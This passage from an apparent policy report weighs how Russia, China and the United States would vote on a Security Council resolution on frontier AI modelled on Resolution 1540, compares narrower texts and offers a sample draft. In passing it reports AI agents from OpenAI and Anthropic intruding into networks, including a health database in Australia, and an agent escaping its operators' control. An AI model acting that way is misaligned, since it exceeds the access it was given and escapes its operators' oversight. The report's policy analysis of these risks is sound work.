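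China went further in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance and in managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable". He said the Council should pay due regard to misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks, and promote a "joint international response". That phrase could mean no more than cooperation between police forces. The summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), is more cautious. It describes the Council as "duty-bound to assist" in AI governance and omits the passage on terrorists. The UN transcript is automatic and the ministry's text is a summary, so Ma's exact words are uncertain. In both versions, China supports a role for the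 Council but wants the UN as a whole to be at the centre of AI governance.

China's objections concern who makes the rules and who loses access to technology. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, and opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). American limits on the sale of advanced chips are the barriers that matter most to Beijing.

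Fu was sharper in September 2026, when he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also criticised exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides, the Hong Kong news agency etnet reports in *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He argued that such groups endanger everyone's security by splitting technical standards and leaving systems unable to work together.

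In the same speech Fu asked for more international regulation than any American official has supported since January 2025. He wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards, better law and emergency response measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian account based on Politico's reporting. He also said that technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight. Testing and incident reporting would fit this list quite well. The word "consensus" is the difficulty, because China uses it for decisions in which every country takes part.

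No Chinese company spoke at the meeting to support or dispute this, although DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief it, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

China might well support a resolution limited to terrorists, given what it said in 2023 and 2025, but it is more likely to abstain on the full text than to vote for it. It would want a clause protecting peaceful access, as it did in 2004, and wording to stop governments from using the resolution to justify new export restrictions. Money and training for developing countries would make its support more likely, because Beijing presents itself as their advocate. At a March 2026 briefing on the 1540 Committee, Fu stressed the legitimate security concerns of all nations, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*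 (2026).

China would find the customer check the hardest clause to accept. American firms run many of the largest cloud services, so an American company would often have to examine a Chinese customer and pass the results to Washington. China could ask that the check apply equally to all customers, that providers report only to their own governments, and that they have no right to refuse service because of nationality. American officials would see that last condition as an attack on their export controls.

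China is also reluctant to block a resolution by itself. From 2000 to 2025 it vetoed only drafts that Russia vetoed too. If Russia abstained on an AI resolution, China would probably abstain as well, unless the text threatened its access to chips.

### The United States

The American position changed with the administration. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, the American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, reminded members that the Council already had experience with dual-use capabilities, and welcomed discussion of "when and how to take action" against misuse of AI by governments or non-state actors. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a meeting called by the United States and asked members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", according to the United Nations transcript. No permanent member has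 come closer to asking for an AI counterpart to Resolution 1540.

President Donald Trump returned to office a month later. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He called a fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress. He repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, saying "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The September 2026 speech therefore restated a policy that officials had held for a year while the models became much more capable.

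The language did become stronger. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any global scheme to control what he now calls superintelligence. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that he did so days before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping. Kratsios repeated the rejection in the Council the next day. He added that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also warned that international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance" and advised other governments to regulate for their own people, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

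An American veto of the full text is at least as likely as a Russian or Chinese one, because the United States objects to the substance as well as the forum. Russia and China both say that the UN should have a leading role in AI, and most of their complaints would no longer apply if the same rules came from a process open to all states. The United States would still object, whichever forum governments used to write the rules.

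Washington also has the most to lose. About three-quarters of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025 was in the United States, and the leading frontier developers are American. A universal duty to test models and check customers would apply to everyone in law, but the costs of daily compliance would fall first on American companies that Trump wants to keep ahead of China. Russia has few frontier developers to protect, so for Moscow the main drawback would be an unwelcome precedent.

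The United States would also be willing to oppose a resolution alone. In September 2025 it vetoed a draft on a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. A sponsor could not count on embarrassment to make the United States abstain, though it perhaps could with China.

There is also a reasonable case that the United States would accept such a resolution. In 2004 the permanent members accepted Resolution 1540 partly because they already did most of what it required. Kratsios told the Council that the United States had worked with frontier laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. If it already does these things, a duty to do them might seem to require little change. He also advised other countries to regulate for themselves, which is similar to how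 Resolution 1540 has each state write its own law.

However, the American measures are mostly policy, which the administration can drop at any time. A decision under Chapter VII would make them an international obligation and strengthen the case for a federal law on frontier AI. Kratsios spoke of pursuing "permissionless innovation", and a binding duty to test models before release would amount to requiring permission. He gave that speech at the meeting where Altman and Amodei asked for international standards, so their requests do not seem to have persuaded him.

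To win an abstention from the current US administration, the resolution would have to omit any global standard for models, any new institution and any duty on law-abiding companies. It would then cover only terrorists, thieves and smugglers, and would no longer be the resolution this report considers. The American position could also change under the next president, who takes office in January 2029. The difference between Blinken's speech and Kratsios's shows how far that position can move within a year.

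### The forums of the General Assembly

Russia and China welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance when the General Assembly created them in August 2025. Russia contrasted them with the Security Council and hoped for discussions that respect state sovereignty. China called them important platforms for building consensus (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

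Both bodies appeal to Moscow and Beijing because every state takes part in the Dialogue, which leaves Western governments a small minority, and because neither body can bind anyone. A government therefore gives up almost nothing by supporting them. Russian and Chinese enthusiasm is good evidence that the two want the discussion to happen there, but it does little to show that either would accept duties on its own developers.

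The United States also dislikes these forums. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. That month in New Delhi, Kratsios complained that too many international forums, including the Global Dialogue, maintain an atmosphere of fear, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη: Οι ΗΠΑ λένε «όχι» σε παγκόσμια διακυβέρνηση της ΑΙ* (2026), Flash's Greek version of an Agence France-Presse report.

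A preamble that praised the panel and the Dialogue, and asked the Council to follow their advice, would address many of Russia's and China's objections, but it would also tie the resolution to two bodies that the United States distrusts. The safest wording would mention both bodies once, without giving them a task.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly on AI. On 25 September 2026, two days after they clashed in the Council, the US government announced that a summit between Trump and Xi had produced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while a Chinese statement the next day called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according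 to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, and neither government is known to have published a result from it.

The 2026 deal between the United States and China has a precedent. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Blinken mentioned to the Council the following month. Both agreements deal with a danger that the two governments share, and neither gives anyone else a say. The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 deal as narrow and suggests that such efforts might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes.

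A bilateral channel avoids what the Trump administration dislikes about global governance. The administration can talk to its main competitor without an international regulator, and stop when it chooses. China gets recognition as the other leading AI power, which helps to explain why it was willing to join bilateral talks even though it condemns exclusive groups.

The channel between Washington and Beijing could make a Council resolution either less or more likely. If it works, both governments may see less need for a resolution, although the rest of the world would still be exposed. Such a channel would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent entered a health database there. But Resolution 1540 began as a private negotiation among the permanent members, and an incident notice that the United States and China had already tried out between themselves would be much easier to offer to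 the other thirteen Council members than one drafted in Paris.

The two have shown little sign so far of moving closer to agreement in the Council. At an open debate on emerging technology and maritime security in October, Fu spoke of the risk of losing control over autonomous systems and called for developing countries to have an equal part in writing the rules, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News' *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري* (2026). In November he warned against technology barriers, confrontation between blocs and an inflated idea of national security, according to the same site's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة* (2026). China had made each of these complaints before the summit.

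### Climate and security, December 2021

Two failed drafts show how the three states vote in practice. The earlier one, a draft on climate change by Ireland and Niger, came to a vote on 13 December 2021. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies and to report on those risks within two years. It imposed no duty to cut emissions. More than 110 states co-sponsored it.

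Twelve members, including the United States, voted in favour. Russia vetoed the draft, India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia said the text would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where all states take part.

Russia uses the same arguments about AI, and the climate vote shows that it is prepared to veto a resolution over them even when the text asks very little and has many co-sponsors. Russia may have found that veto easier because India, a large developing country, also voted against the resolution. India is not on the Council in 2026 or 2027, so Russia would have to find another member to vote with it. Russia has also linked the two subjects itself. At the December 2024 AI meeting, it accused American scientists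 and politicians of helping to create a religion of "climate alarmism".

The comparison is imperfect because climate change already had a universal treaty and a yearly negotiation that critics could point to as the proper place, while frontier AI has only the Dialogue, which has barely begun. Sponsors could fairly say that the Council would not be disrupting an established process, which would somewhat weaken the Russian argument.

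### Weapons in outer space, April 2024

The Council voted on the other draft, from the United States and Japan, on 24 April 2024. The draft reaffirmed the duty under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and urged states not to develop such weapons for that purpose. Shortly before the vote, American officials had said that Russia was working on a nuclear weapon to attack satellites.

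Russia and China first proposed an amendment to extend the text to all weapons in space. It failed with seven votes in favour, seven against and one abstention, as it needed nine in favour. Thirteen members then voted for the draft itself, Russia voted against it and China abstained. Russia called the American initiative a cynical ploy and said the text was too narrow because it did not cover other weapons in space.

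This case is more discouraging for an AI resolution than the climate vote. Russia vetoed a text that mostly repeated its existing obligations under the 1967 treaty, and it saw the draft as an accusation. The United States could see a resolution on frontier AI in the same way, particularly if the preamble cited the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sponsors would do better to describe the danger without naming the companies, much as Resolution 1540 left out Pakistan and the Khan network.

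If Britain and France tabled an AI text, China or Russia could propose a similar amendment condemning technology barriers. Many developing countries would like it, but the United States could veto it. China and Russia could then cite the veto as a reason to oppose the whole resolution, and some developing countries might withdraw their support.

In both cases China acted in line with its record, sharing some of Russia's objections but abstaining and leaving the veto to Russia. The American votes are less useful for predicting future ones, because the Biden administration cast both.

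Neither draft was about non-state actors, so they are limited evidence of how the three states would vote on a resolution modelled on 1540. In 2004 every permanent member could vote to restrain terrorists. The United States in 2023 and China in 2023 and 2025 expressed concern about similar misuse of AI. Russia did not raise it in its speeches of December 2024 and September 2025, though it has supported the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions for more than twenty years.

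### From stated positions to likely votes

| State | Stated position | Inferred vote on the full text | What might produce an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The Council is the wrong forum; states should set controls nationally and talk by consensus | Probable veto | Broad support from developing countries, and no role for Western sanctions lists |
| China | The UN should be at the centre; no exclusive groups or technology barriers | Probable abstention | Protection of peaceful access, and no endorsement of export controls |
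| United States | No global governance of AI, in any forum | Probable veto | No global standards, no new institution and no duties on lawful companies |

Russia has vetoed milder texts for the same reasons it now gives on AI, but it has yielded before when enough other governments wanted a resolution. The United States has not vetoed an AI text, so the forecast of its vote relies on the breadth of its statements, the cost to its companies and its vote against the scientific panel. The forecast for China is the least certain because it depends on the wording and on what Russia does.

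The two probable vetoes also affect each other. If Russia announced that it would block the text, the United States could abstain and let Moscow take the blame. That abstention would not mean that Washington had accepted the duties, so sponsors who then spent months satisfying Russia might still face an American veto.

### Counting to nine

If all three abstain, the sponsors will need nine votes from the remaining twelve members. The climate draft won twelve votes and the space draft thirteen, which suggests that elected members will often support a text on a new danger, though both drafts would have required less of them than an AI resolution would.

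| Members | Votes in 2026 | Votes in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| France and the United Kingdom | 2 | 2 |
| The two seats of Western Europe and others | 2 (Denmark, Greece) | 2 (new members) |
| Latvia | 1 | 1 |
| Panama and Somalia, then their successors | 2 | 2 |
| Pakistan, then its successor | 1 | 1 |
| Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia | 4 | 4 |
| China, Russia and the United States | 3 | 3 |

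In 2026 the sponsors could start with seven votes. France and Britain want international rules. At the September 2025 debate, Denmark supported a cohesive global framework, and Greece said the Council must rise to govern the age of AI. Panama's foreign minister was the most explicit, saying that the world urgently needed an international framework for developing and deploying AI, that private developers could not go on escaping public scrutiny, and that the Council must promote independent auditing. Somalia wanted the Council to champion comprehensive guidelines on the use of AI in peacekeeping and security operations, with accountability for misuse. Latvia, which joined in 2026, has asked for testing and incident reports.

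Seven is probably an overestimate, because states that support a framework may not vote for binding duties. Latvia's ambassador has said that global AI rules are the Assembly's task, and Greece has since warned the Council not to displace the bodies that write technical rules. Even if all seven voted in favour, the sponsors would need two more votes from Pakistan, Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia.

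Pakistan is a possible eighth vote. In September 2025 its defence minister complained about the lack of global standards and legal guardrails for AI, and insisted that AI governance draw its legitimacy from the UN and that nobody use the technology for coercion or monopoly. But Pakistan led the resistance to Council legislation in 2004 and has close ties with China, so it would probably wait to see what China did. The other four have said less about frontier AI, and some have reasons not to annoy the United States. Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo relies on American mediation in its conflict with Rwanda. Even if the United States abstained, they might not vote in favour if American diplomats were privately asking them to abstain too.

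The vote count becomes harder to estimate on 1 January 2027, when Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave. Austria, Germany and Portugal were the candidates for the two Western seats. All three belong to the European Union, whose AI Act is already in force, so those two votes should change little. Portugal told the Council in 2025 that the Council had a decisive role in ensuring that AI serves the common good, but the measures it proposed were practical, such as guides and better risk analysis.

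The loss of Panama and Somalia matters more. The sponsors of a 2027 text would start with five votes, from France, Britain, Latvia and the two new Western members. They would need four more from the other seven elected members: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, and one new member each from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Asia-Pacific region. Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe had the backing of their regional groups, while Kyrgyzstan and the Philippines competed for the Asia-Pacific seat. The Philippines co-sponsored Resolution 1540, whereas Kyrgyzstan is a military ally of Russia.

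If China voted yes, the sponsors would need only three of those seven, and China's support would probably lead others to vote yes too. But in return China would want language on access and technology barriers, and that language would make an American abstention less likely.

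## Narrower resolutions that might escape a veto

A sponsor who expects two vetoes can propose a narrower text. This section compares seven, from a presidential statement on AI to a resolution on human control of nuclear launches. How much each would add depends on how far Resolution 1540 already covers cases where a terrorist gets technical help from an AI model instead of a scientist.

### What Resolution 1540 already covers

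A member of a terrorist group who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium for use as a weapon, and gets usable instructions, is already committing a crime in any state that has carried out paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540. So is anyone who knowingly set up the model for him. The company that runs the chatbot is harder to prosecute. Paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw assistance, but criminal courts usually want proof that the helper knew what he was helping with, and a company whose model answered a cleverly disguised question did not know.

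Paragraph 3 might also cover the company, because it requires controls on "related materials", which include technology on a recognised control list. In export control law, technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps common lists of chemical and biological items, which include many dangerous bacteria. But the lists exempt information that is already public, and the argument against the company would probably fail because of that exemption. This is uncertain because a model trained on published papers can combine them into a procedure that appears in none of them. The exemption's drafters did not have that case in mind, and a court could decide it either way.

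The model's weights are harder still to bring within paragraph 3. A general-purpose model has thousands of harmless uses, so few regulators would classify its weights as information needed for a weapon. Regulators would have a stronger case with a model trained specifically on pathogen data. A government could also list weights by name, as the United States briefly did in 2025.

Export officials use the term "intangible transfer" for technology sent by email, download or conversation. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the UN Security Council urged states to "control access to intangible transfers of technology". This imposed no duty, because the Council only urged states to act, and it did not invoke Chapter VII. The preamble of Resolution 1977 (2011) is closer to the chatbot example, because it emphasises the need to control both such transfers and access "to information that could be used for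 weapons of mass destruction". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a resolution but does not bind states by itself.

In paragraph 7 of Resolution 2325 (2016), the Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out Resolution 1540. In paragraph 8, it asked the 1540 Committee to take note of how non-state actors might use those advances for proliferation. It repeated both paragraphs almost unchanged as paragraphs 14 and 15 of Resolution 2663 (2022). None of these paragraphs mentions AI or creates a binding duty, but a government that ignored AI when it next revised its control list would be disregarding a request the Council has made twice.

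Resolution 1540 therefore reaches the terrorist and his knowing helper, but it reaches a company whose model helped him unwittingly only in unusual cases.

### A reading that finds a larger gap

Punzi thinks much more is missing. She argues that AI bears on the resolution in two ways. It could control a weapon of mass destruction, choosing and attacking targets without human approval, or it could become such a weapon itself. She puts two quite different dangers in the second category. AI, like 3D printing and synthetic biology, makes the existing weapons easier to produce. Generative AI could also do mass harm on its own, because convincing fakes can manipulate voters, spread extremist propaganda and undermine democracy.

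Punzi's legal argument depends on excluding dual-use technology, because she reads every provision as concerning things specifically intended to spread these weapons. But the definition of "related materials" has no such condition. Control lists include fermenters and machine tools, although nearly everyone who buys them has an innocent purpose, and paragraph 6 encourages states to draw up more such lists. Punzi also cites the preamble's statement that peaceful uses should not serve "as a cover for proliferation", but the Council would have had no reason to include that warning if it had meant to exclude dual-use technology.

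Punzi also overstates what the later resolutions contain. She writes that they acknowledge the possible harm from AI, but they refer to science and technology in general. She reads paragraph 7 of Resolution 2325 as expressing concern about states misusing new technology, but in that paragraph, states are the authorities that have to keep their controls up to date.

A drafter should not follow her in treating generative AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Disinformation can do serious damage, but Resolution 1540 covers three kinds of weapon, and adding false or extremist content would give governments a Chapter VII excuse to police speech. The evidence she reports also gives little support for using the resolution as a model. In late 2023, OpenAI rated its models a low risk for helping to create weapons of mass destruction and a medium risk for cyberattacks, which Resolution 1540 does not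 cover. Those ratings are nearly three years old and are not a reliable guide to today's models.

Her recommendation that someone write guidelines is more convincing than her reading of the law. The 1540 Committee could start on these without a new resolution, though one unwilling committee member could still block a guide on AI. In Resolution 1977, the Council already asked the Committee to identify effective practices and consider a technical reference guide for states to use voluntarily, and encouraged it to draw on private-sector expertise.

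### The counter-terrorism statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, twelve days before it heard from the AI executives, the Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism, which gave it a chance to name AI in an agreed text. France had called the meeting, held on the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks on the United States. Every member had to agree to the statement, so it gives some idea of what the Council will accept on technology when its members broadly share an aim.

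According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and other communications technologies. It also mentioned drones that terrorists use to attack infrastructure and to smuggle drugs and arms. The Council accepted that new technology can also help counter-terrorism, and stressed that states need to cooperate. Newsbomb's *ΟΗΕ - Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας* (2026), a fuller summary from a Greek news agency, lists recruitment, incitement, financing, planning and preparation among the uses that worried the Council, and adds cryptocurrencies. Neither summary mentions AI.

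Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* (2026) gives a different impression. It quotes a unanimous "press statement" that calls for a system to counter terrorist use of "new technologies, drones, satellites, social media, artificial intelligence". Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* (2026) carries the same agency story, so the two count as one source. A press statement is distinct from a presidential statement and less formal. The quoted words also resemble remarks to the meeting by the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, who warned that extremists were using drones, commercial satellite services and AI, according to Khaama Press' *France Warns ISIS-K Has Become One of Islamic State’s Most Active Global* (2026). The reporter may have mistaken French remarks for a Council text. The presidential statement probably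 referred to new technologies without naming AI, though only the full text could settle this.

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which reproduces a UN News item from the day of the meeting, mentions "reportedly tense talks" over references to particular groups and new language on technology. It does not identify who objected or to what wording. The text did name groups, since Newsbomb lists Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, the Pakistani Taliban and the Sahel group JNIM among those the Council mentioned. Members may have compromised on a reference to AI to reach agreement, but no report says so.

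Lack of information cannot explain why members left AI out. At a briefing in February 2026, speakers warned that Islamic State and its affiliates were making more use of advanced AI (UN, 2026, summary of the 10101st meeting). In August, another briefer told the Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (UN, 2026, summary of the 10205th meeting).

The Council issues presidential statements on counter-terrorism fairly often, and sponsors could raise AI again in the next one. Before this statement, it had adopted one in December 2022, as ThePrint's *Under India’s presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* reported at the time, and another in 2025, according to a UN (2025) press release. Free Press Journal's *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden* (2026) was therefore wrong to call this statement the first in five years.

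The statement is a mildly discouraging test case. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the meeting that condemning terrorism was one of the few things the Council does unanimously, yet even on that subject its members apparently settled for general wording. But a resolution could be more precise because, unlike the statement, it would not need the consent of every elected member.

### A statement, or a few words in an existing resolution

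The least ambitious candidate is a presidential statement on AI and international security. The Council could express concern that AI may help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction, and promise to follow the subject. The statement would contain no global rules, so it would avoid the American objection to them. Russia would still dislike using the Council as the forum, but it accepted the statement on science in October 2024 and might accept another that stayed general. China would probably want a line on access to AI for peaceful purposes.

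Such a statement would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from frontier AI. Its value would be as groundwork for a later resolution, but Resolution 1540 came twelve years after the 1992 statement, and a similar delay would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

A paragraph in the next resolution on the 1540 Committee would do slightly more. The simplest version would add the words "including artificial intelligence" to the sentence about rapid advances in science and technology that the Council has already adopted twice. Russia could still call this premature, as it has called any discussion of AI and non-proliferation in the Council. But after twenty years of Council resolutions on proliferation, Russia would find it harder to argue that the subject was outside the Council's remit. The United States would have no new standard or institution to object to.

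Sponsors could propose language on AI at the next review of Resolution 1540, due in 2027, rather than wait until the committee's mandate expires in November 2032. The Council has asked for a review about every five years, and the 2016 review ended in Resolution 2325. Raising AI in 2027 would also be safer, because the committee would continue if the talks failed. In 2032, any permanent member could threaten to veto the committee's renewal unless a phrase it opposed was removed.

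The practical effect would be small. Some governments might check whether their control lists cover specialised biological models, and the committee could discuss AI without first arguing over whether it was allowed to.

### Weapons and terrorism

A separate resolution against non-state actors using AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would have the strongest legal basis of the seven, because it could rely on the finding already in Resolution 1540. Each state would write its own law, which would also avoid the disagreement CADE recorded in 2025 over whether AI should be governed centrally or nationally.

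China has twice said that terrorist misuse of AI is a matter for the Council. The Trump administration has not supported a resolution on it, but in September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would use AI to verify it. American diplomats could present a narrow text as part of that effort. Russia would still object that the subject is premature, and sponsors would have to weaken that objection by recruiting supporters among governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

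This text would slightly reduce one of the gravest risks. It could deter people who knowingly sell access to a model or remove its safeguards for a weapons plot. It would do little to stop a lone user who tricks a public chatbot, and nothing to stop an AI system from acting against its operators' wishes.

A resolution on terrorist use of AI in general might pass more easily, because the Council has extended its counter-terrorism rules several times since 2001. The September statement already contains most of the language on recruitment, financing and planning. Russia and China have long supported counter-terrorism texts, and a ban on helping terrorists would cost American companies little.

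It is nevertheless less suited to frontier AI. Propaganda and translation do not require the most capable models, so the resolution would mainly concern cheap tools that anyone can run. It would not cover criminals with no political aim, and a government could cite a duty to stop "terrorist use of AI" to justify searching its opponents' chatbot conversations. Sponsors could limit this by restricting the text to weapons of mass destruction, but that would turn it into the previous candidate.

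### Stolen weights and reports of incidents

The next candidate would protect model weights from theft by non-state actors. A mild version would require states to make it a crime to steal weights, sell stolen weights or knowingly receive them. A stronger version would also require states to make developers and cloud companies meet a security standard.

The mild form suits the United States, whose companies own many of the models worth stealing. The current administration opposes the kind of duties on lawful companies that the stronger form would impose. China might be suspicious of either form, because American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights, and the resolution would need to exclude it clearly. Russia would probably complain that the Council was protecting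 American property.

Restricting the resolution to non-state actors would help it win votes but weaken its protection. A government could claim that the resolution did not cover hackers acting under its authority, who are probably the thieves that frontier developers have most reason to fear. The text would help against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, who could pass a model to terrorists. Even so, a binding security standard would reduce frontier risk more than any of the texts on terrorism, because it would apply before a model was stolen.

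Incident reporting is the option closest to the events of 2026. A resolution could require a government that learns of a serious AI incident affecting another state to warn that state promptly. Governments could send these warnings through the UN directory of contact points for computer incidents, available since May 2024, without needing a new agency. The United States and China have also agreed on their own incident channel.

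This wording places the duty only on governments, which partly answers the American objection and fits Russia's preference for dealings between governments. China would want American agencies to owe Chinese victims the same notice as British victims. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and if no law requires the company to report the incident, officials may first read about it in the press. Requiring companies to report would close that gap but bring back the American objection in full.

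This is the only one of the seven texts that deals directly with loss of human control. A warning can help the operator of a foreign network shut out an escaped agent, though it cannot prevent the escape. A record of such events would show which safeguards fail.

### Human control of nuclear launches

The most ambitious candidate would have the nuclear-armed states promise that only people, never an AI system, will decide to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution would be short, but it concerns the permanent members' own arsenals, which Resolution 1540 did not restrict.

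The United States and China affirmed the principle together in November 2024, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia is not known to have made one. It says military AI belongs in other forums, and it would be reluctant to discuss its command systems. The Trump administration has not said whether it would support a Council text on a commitment its predecessor made.

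A milder resolution has a precedent in Resolution 2310 (2016), on nuclear testing. The treaty banning all nuclear tests had not come into force, and the Council did not try to impose it. The resolution noted a joint statement in which the five permanent members agreed that a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. It also urged states to keep to their moratoria on testing and stressed that the moratoria were not legally binding. Fourteen members voted for it and Egypt abstained. The Council could treat human control the same way if all five permanent members first agreed on a statement.

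A resolution in which states promise not to let AI systems launch weapons could do a lot of good if a system might otherwise launch one by mistake, though nobody could easily verify the promise. The resolution would not affect how companies train, test or release frontier models.

### How the candidates compare

Britain and France want international rules on AI and have voiced no objection that would apply to the first six candidates. They would, however, look closely at any wording on nuclear launches that affected their deterrents. The table shows how the other three permanent members would respond to each text, inferred from their positions so far.

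| Text | Russia | China | United States | Effect on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | Meets the objection to imposed duties; leaves the objection to the forum | Meets most objections if it protects peaceful access | Meets the objection to global rules | Almost none |
| AI paragraph in a 1540 resolution | Weakens the objection to the forum; leaves the claim that it is premature | Meets most objections | Meets the objections to standards and new institutions | Very small |
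| Non-state use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction | Meets the demand for national control; leaves the claim that it is premature | Meets the concern about access, with a suitable clause | Meets the objection to duties on lawful companies; leaves the dislike of binding AI rules | Small, but on a very grave danger |
| Terrorist use of AI | Largely meets the objection to the forum | Meets most objections | Largely meets the objection to global rules | Very small |
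| Theft of model weights | Leaves the objection to the forum and the suspicion of Western advantage | Leaves the fear of technology barriers | Meets the objection if limited to theft; leaves it if companies must follow a standard | Small, or moderate with a security standard |
| Reports of cross-border incidents | Meets the wish for dealings between governments; leaves the objection to the forum | Meets the demand for equal treatment if all victims get notice | Leaves the objection to international duties, more so if companies must report | Moderate if binding and companies must report |
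| Human control of nuclear launches | Leaves the claim that military AI belongs elsewhere | Meets the substance of its position | Leaves the objection to rules made in the Council | None on developers; possibly large on nuclear war |

The texts with the best chance of adoption would mostly have the least effect on frontier AI. Incident reporting is the main exception, because it would be useful and two of the three governments might accept it. An American veto remains likely, however, if it binds companies. The resolution on non-state weapons is the strongest candidate. It would create a real duty and address a danger that could kill very large numbers of people, and it would not require any of the three governments to change how its industry works.

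### A sample draft

The operative part of that resolution could be quite short. Its preamble would reaffirm the Council's finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens the peace, invoke Chapter VII, and adopt the definition of a non-state actor in Resolution 1540. Four paragraphs could then follow:

1. *Affirms* that paragraphs 1 and 2 of resolution 1540 (2004) apply to the conduct they describe when a non-State actor uses artificial intelligence to carry it out;
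2. *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws, following their national procedures, against any person or entity that knowingly supplies a non-State actor with an artificial intelligence system, or with help in using one, for the purpose of developing, acquiring, manufacturing or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon;
3. *Calls upon* all States to control access to intangible transfers of technology, and to specific technical information, that would materially help a non-State actor to make such a weapon, including where an artificial intelligence system generates the information;
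4. *Decides* that nothing in this resolution sets a technical standard for artificial intelligence systems, requires a licence for their lawful development, or hampers international cooperation on them for peaceful purposes, which no one may use as a cover for proliferation.

The first paragraph begins with "Affirms" because it describes existing law. If the Council used "Decides" instead, a government could argue that Resolution 1540 had not previously applied to AI. The paragraph refers to artificial intelligence in general, without the word "frontier" or a compute threshold, so that it also covers small models trained on biological data. It covers only people who use AI, so an agent that acted on its own would fall outside it.

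The second paragraph contains the only new binding duty. "Any person or entity" includes companies, criminal brokers and individuals who remove a model's safeguards for a fee. "Knowingly" and "for the purpose" protect developers that sell to the public or publish their weights, as well as researchers who ask a model about weapons to test its safeguards. These words would also let careless developers escape liability, which is a real drawback, but a criminal offence based on carelessness would lose US support. "Supplies" should include selling online access to a model as well as handing over a file, and sponsors should state this for the record when introducing the draft. "Following their national procedures" repeats a concession from 2004 and addresses Russia's demand that states choose their own controls.

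The third paragraph takes its main idea from the preamble of Resolution 1977, which all five permanent members accepted. "Specific technical information" and "materially help" narrow that older wording so that it does not cover textbooks or news reports. The reference to information that an AI system "generates" covers the procedure assembled from published papers, which existing control lists may miss. "Calls upon" leaves the paragraph without clear binding force. A binding version would require every government to supervise the answers that AI models give. Washington would reject that requirement, and some other governments would be far too eager to carry it out.

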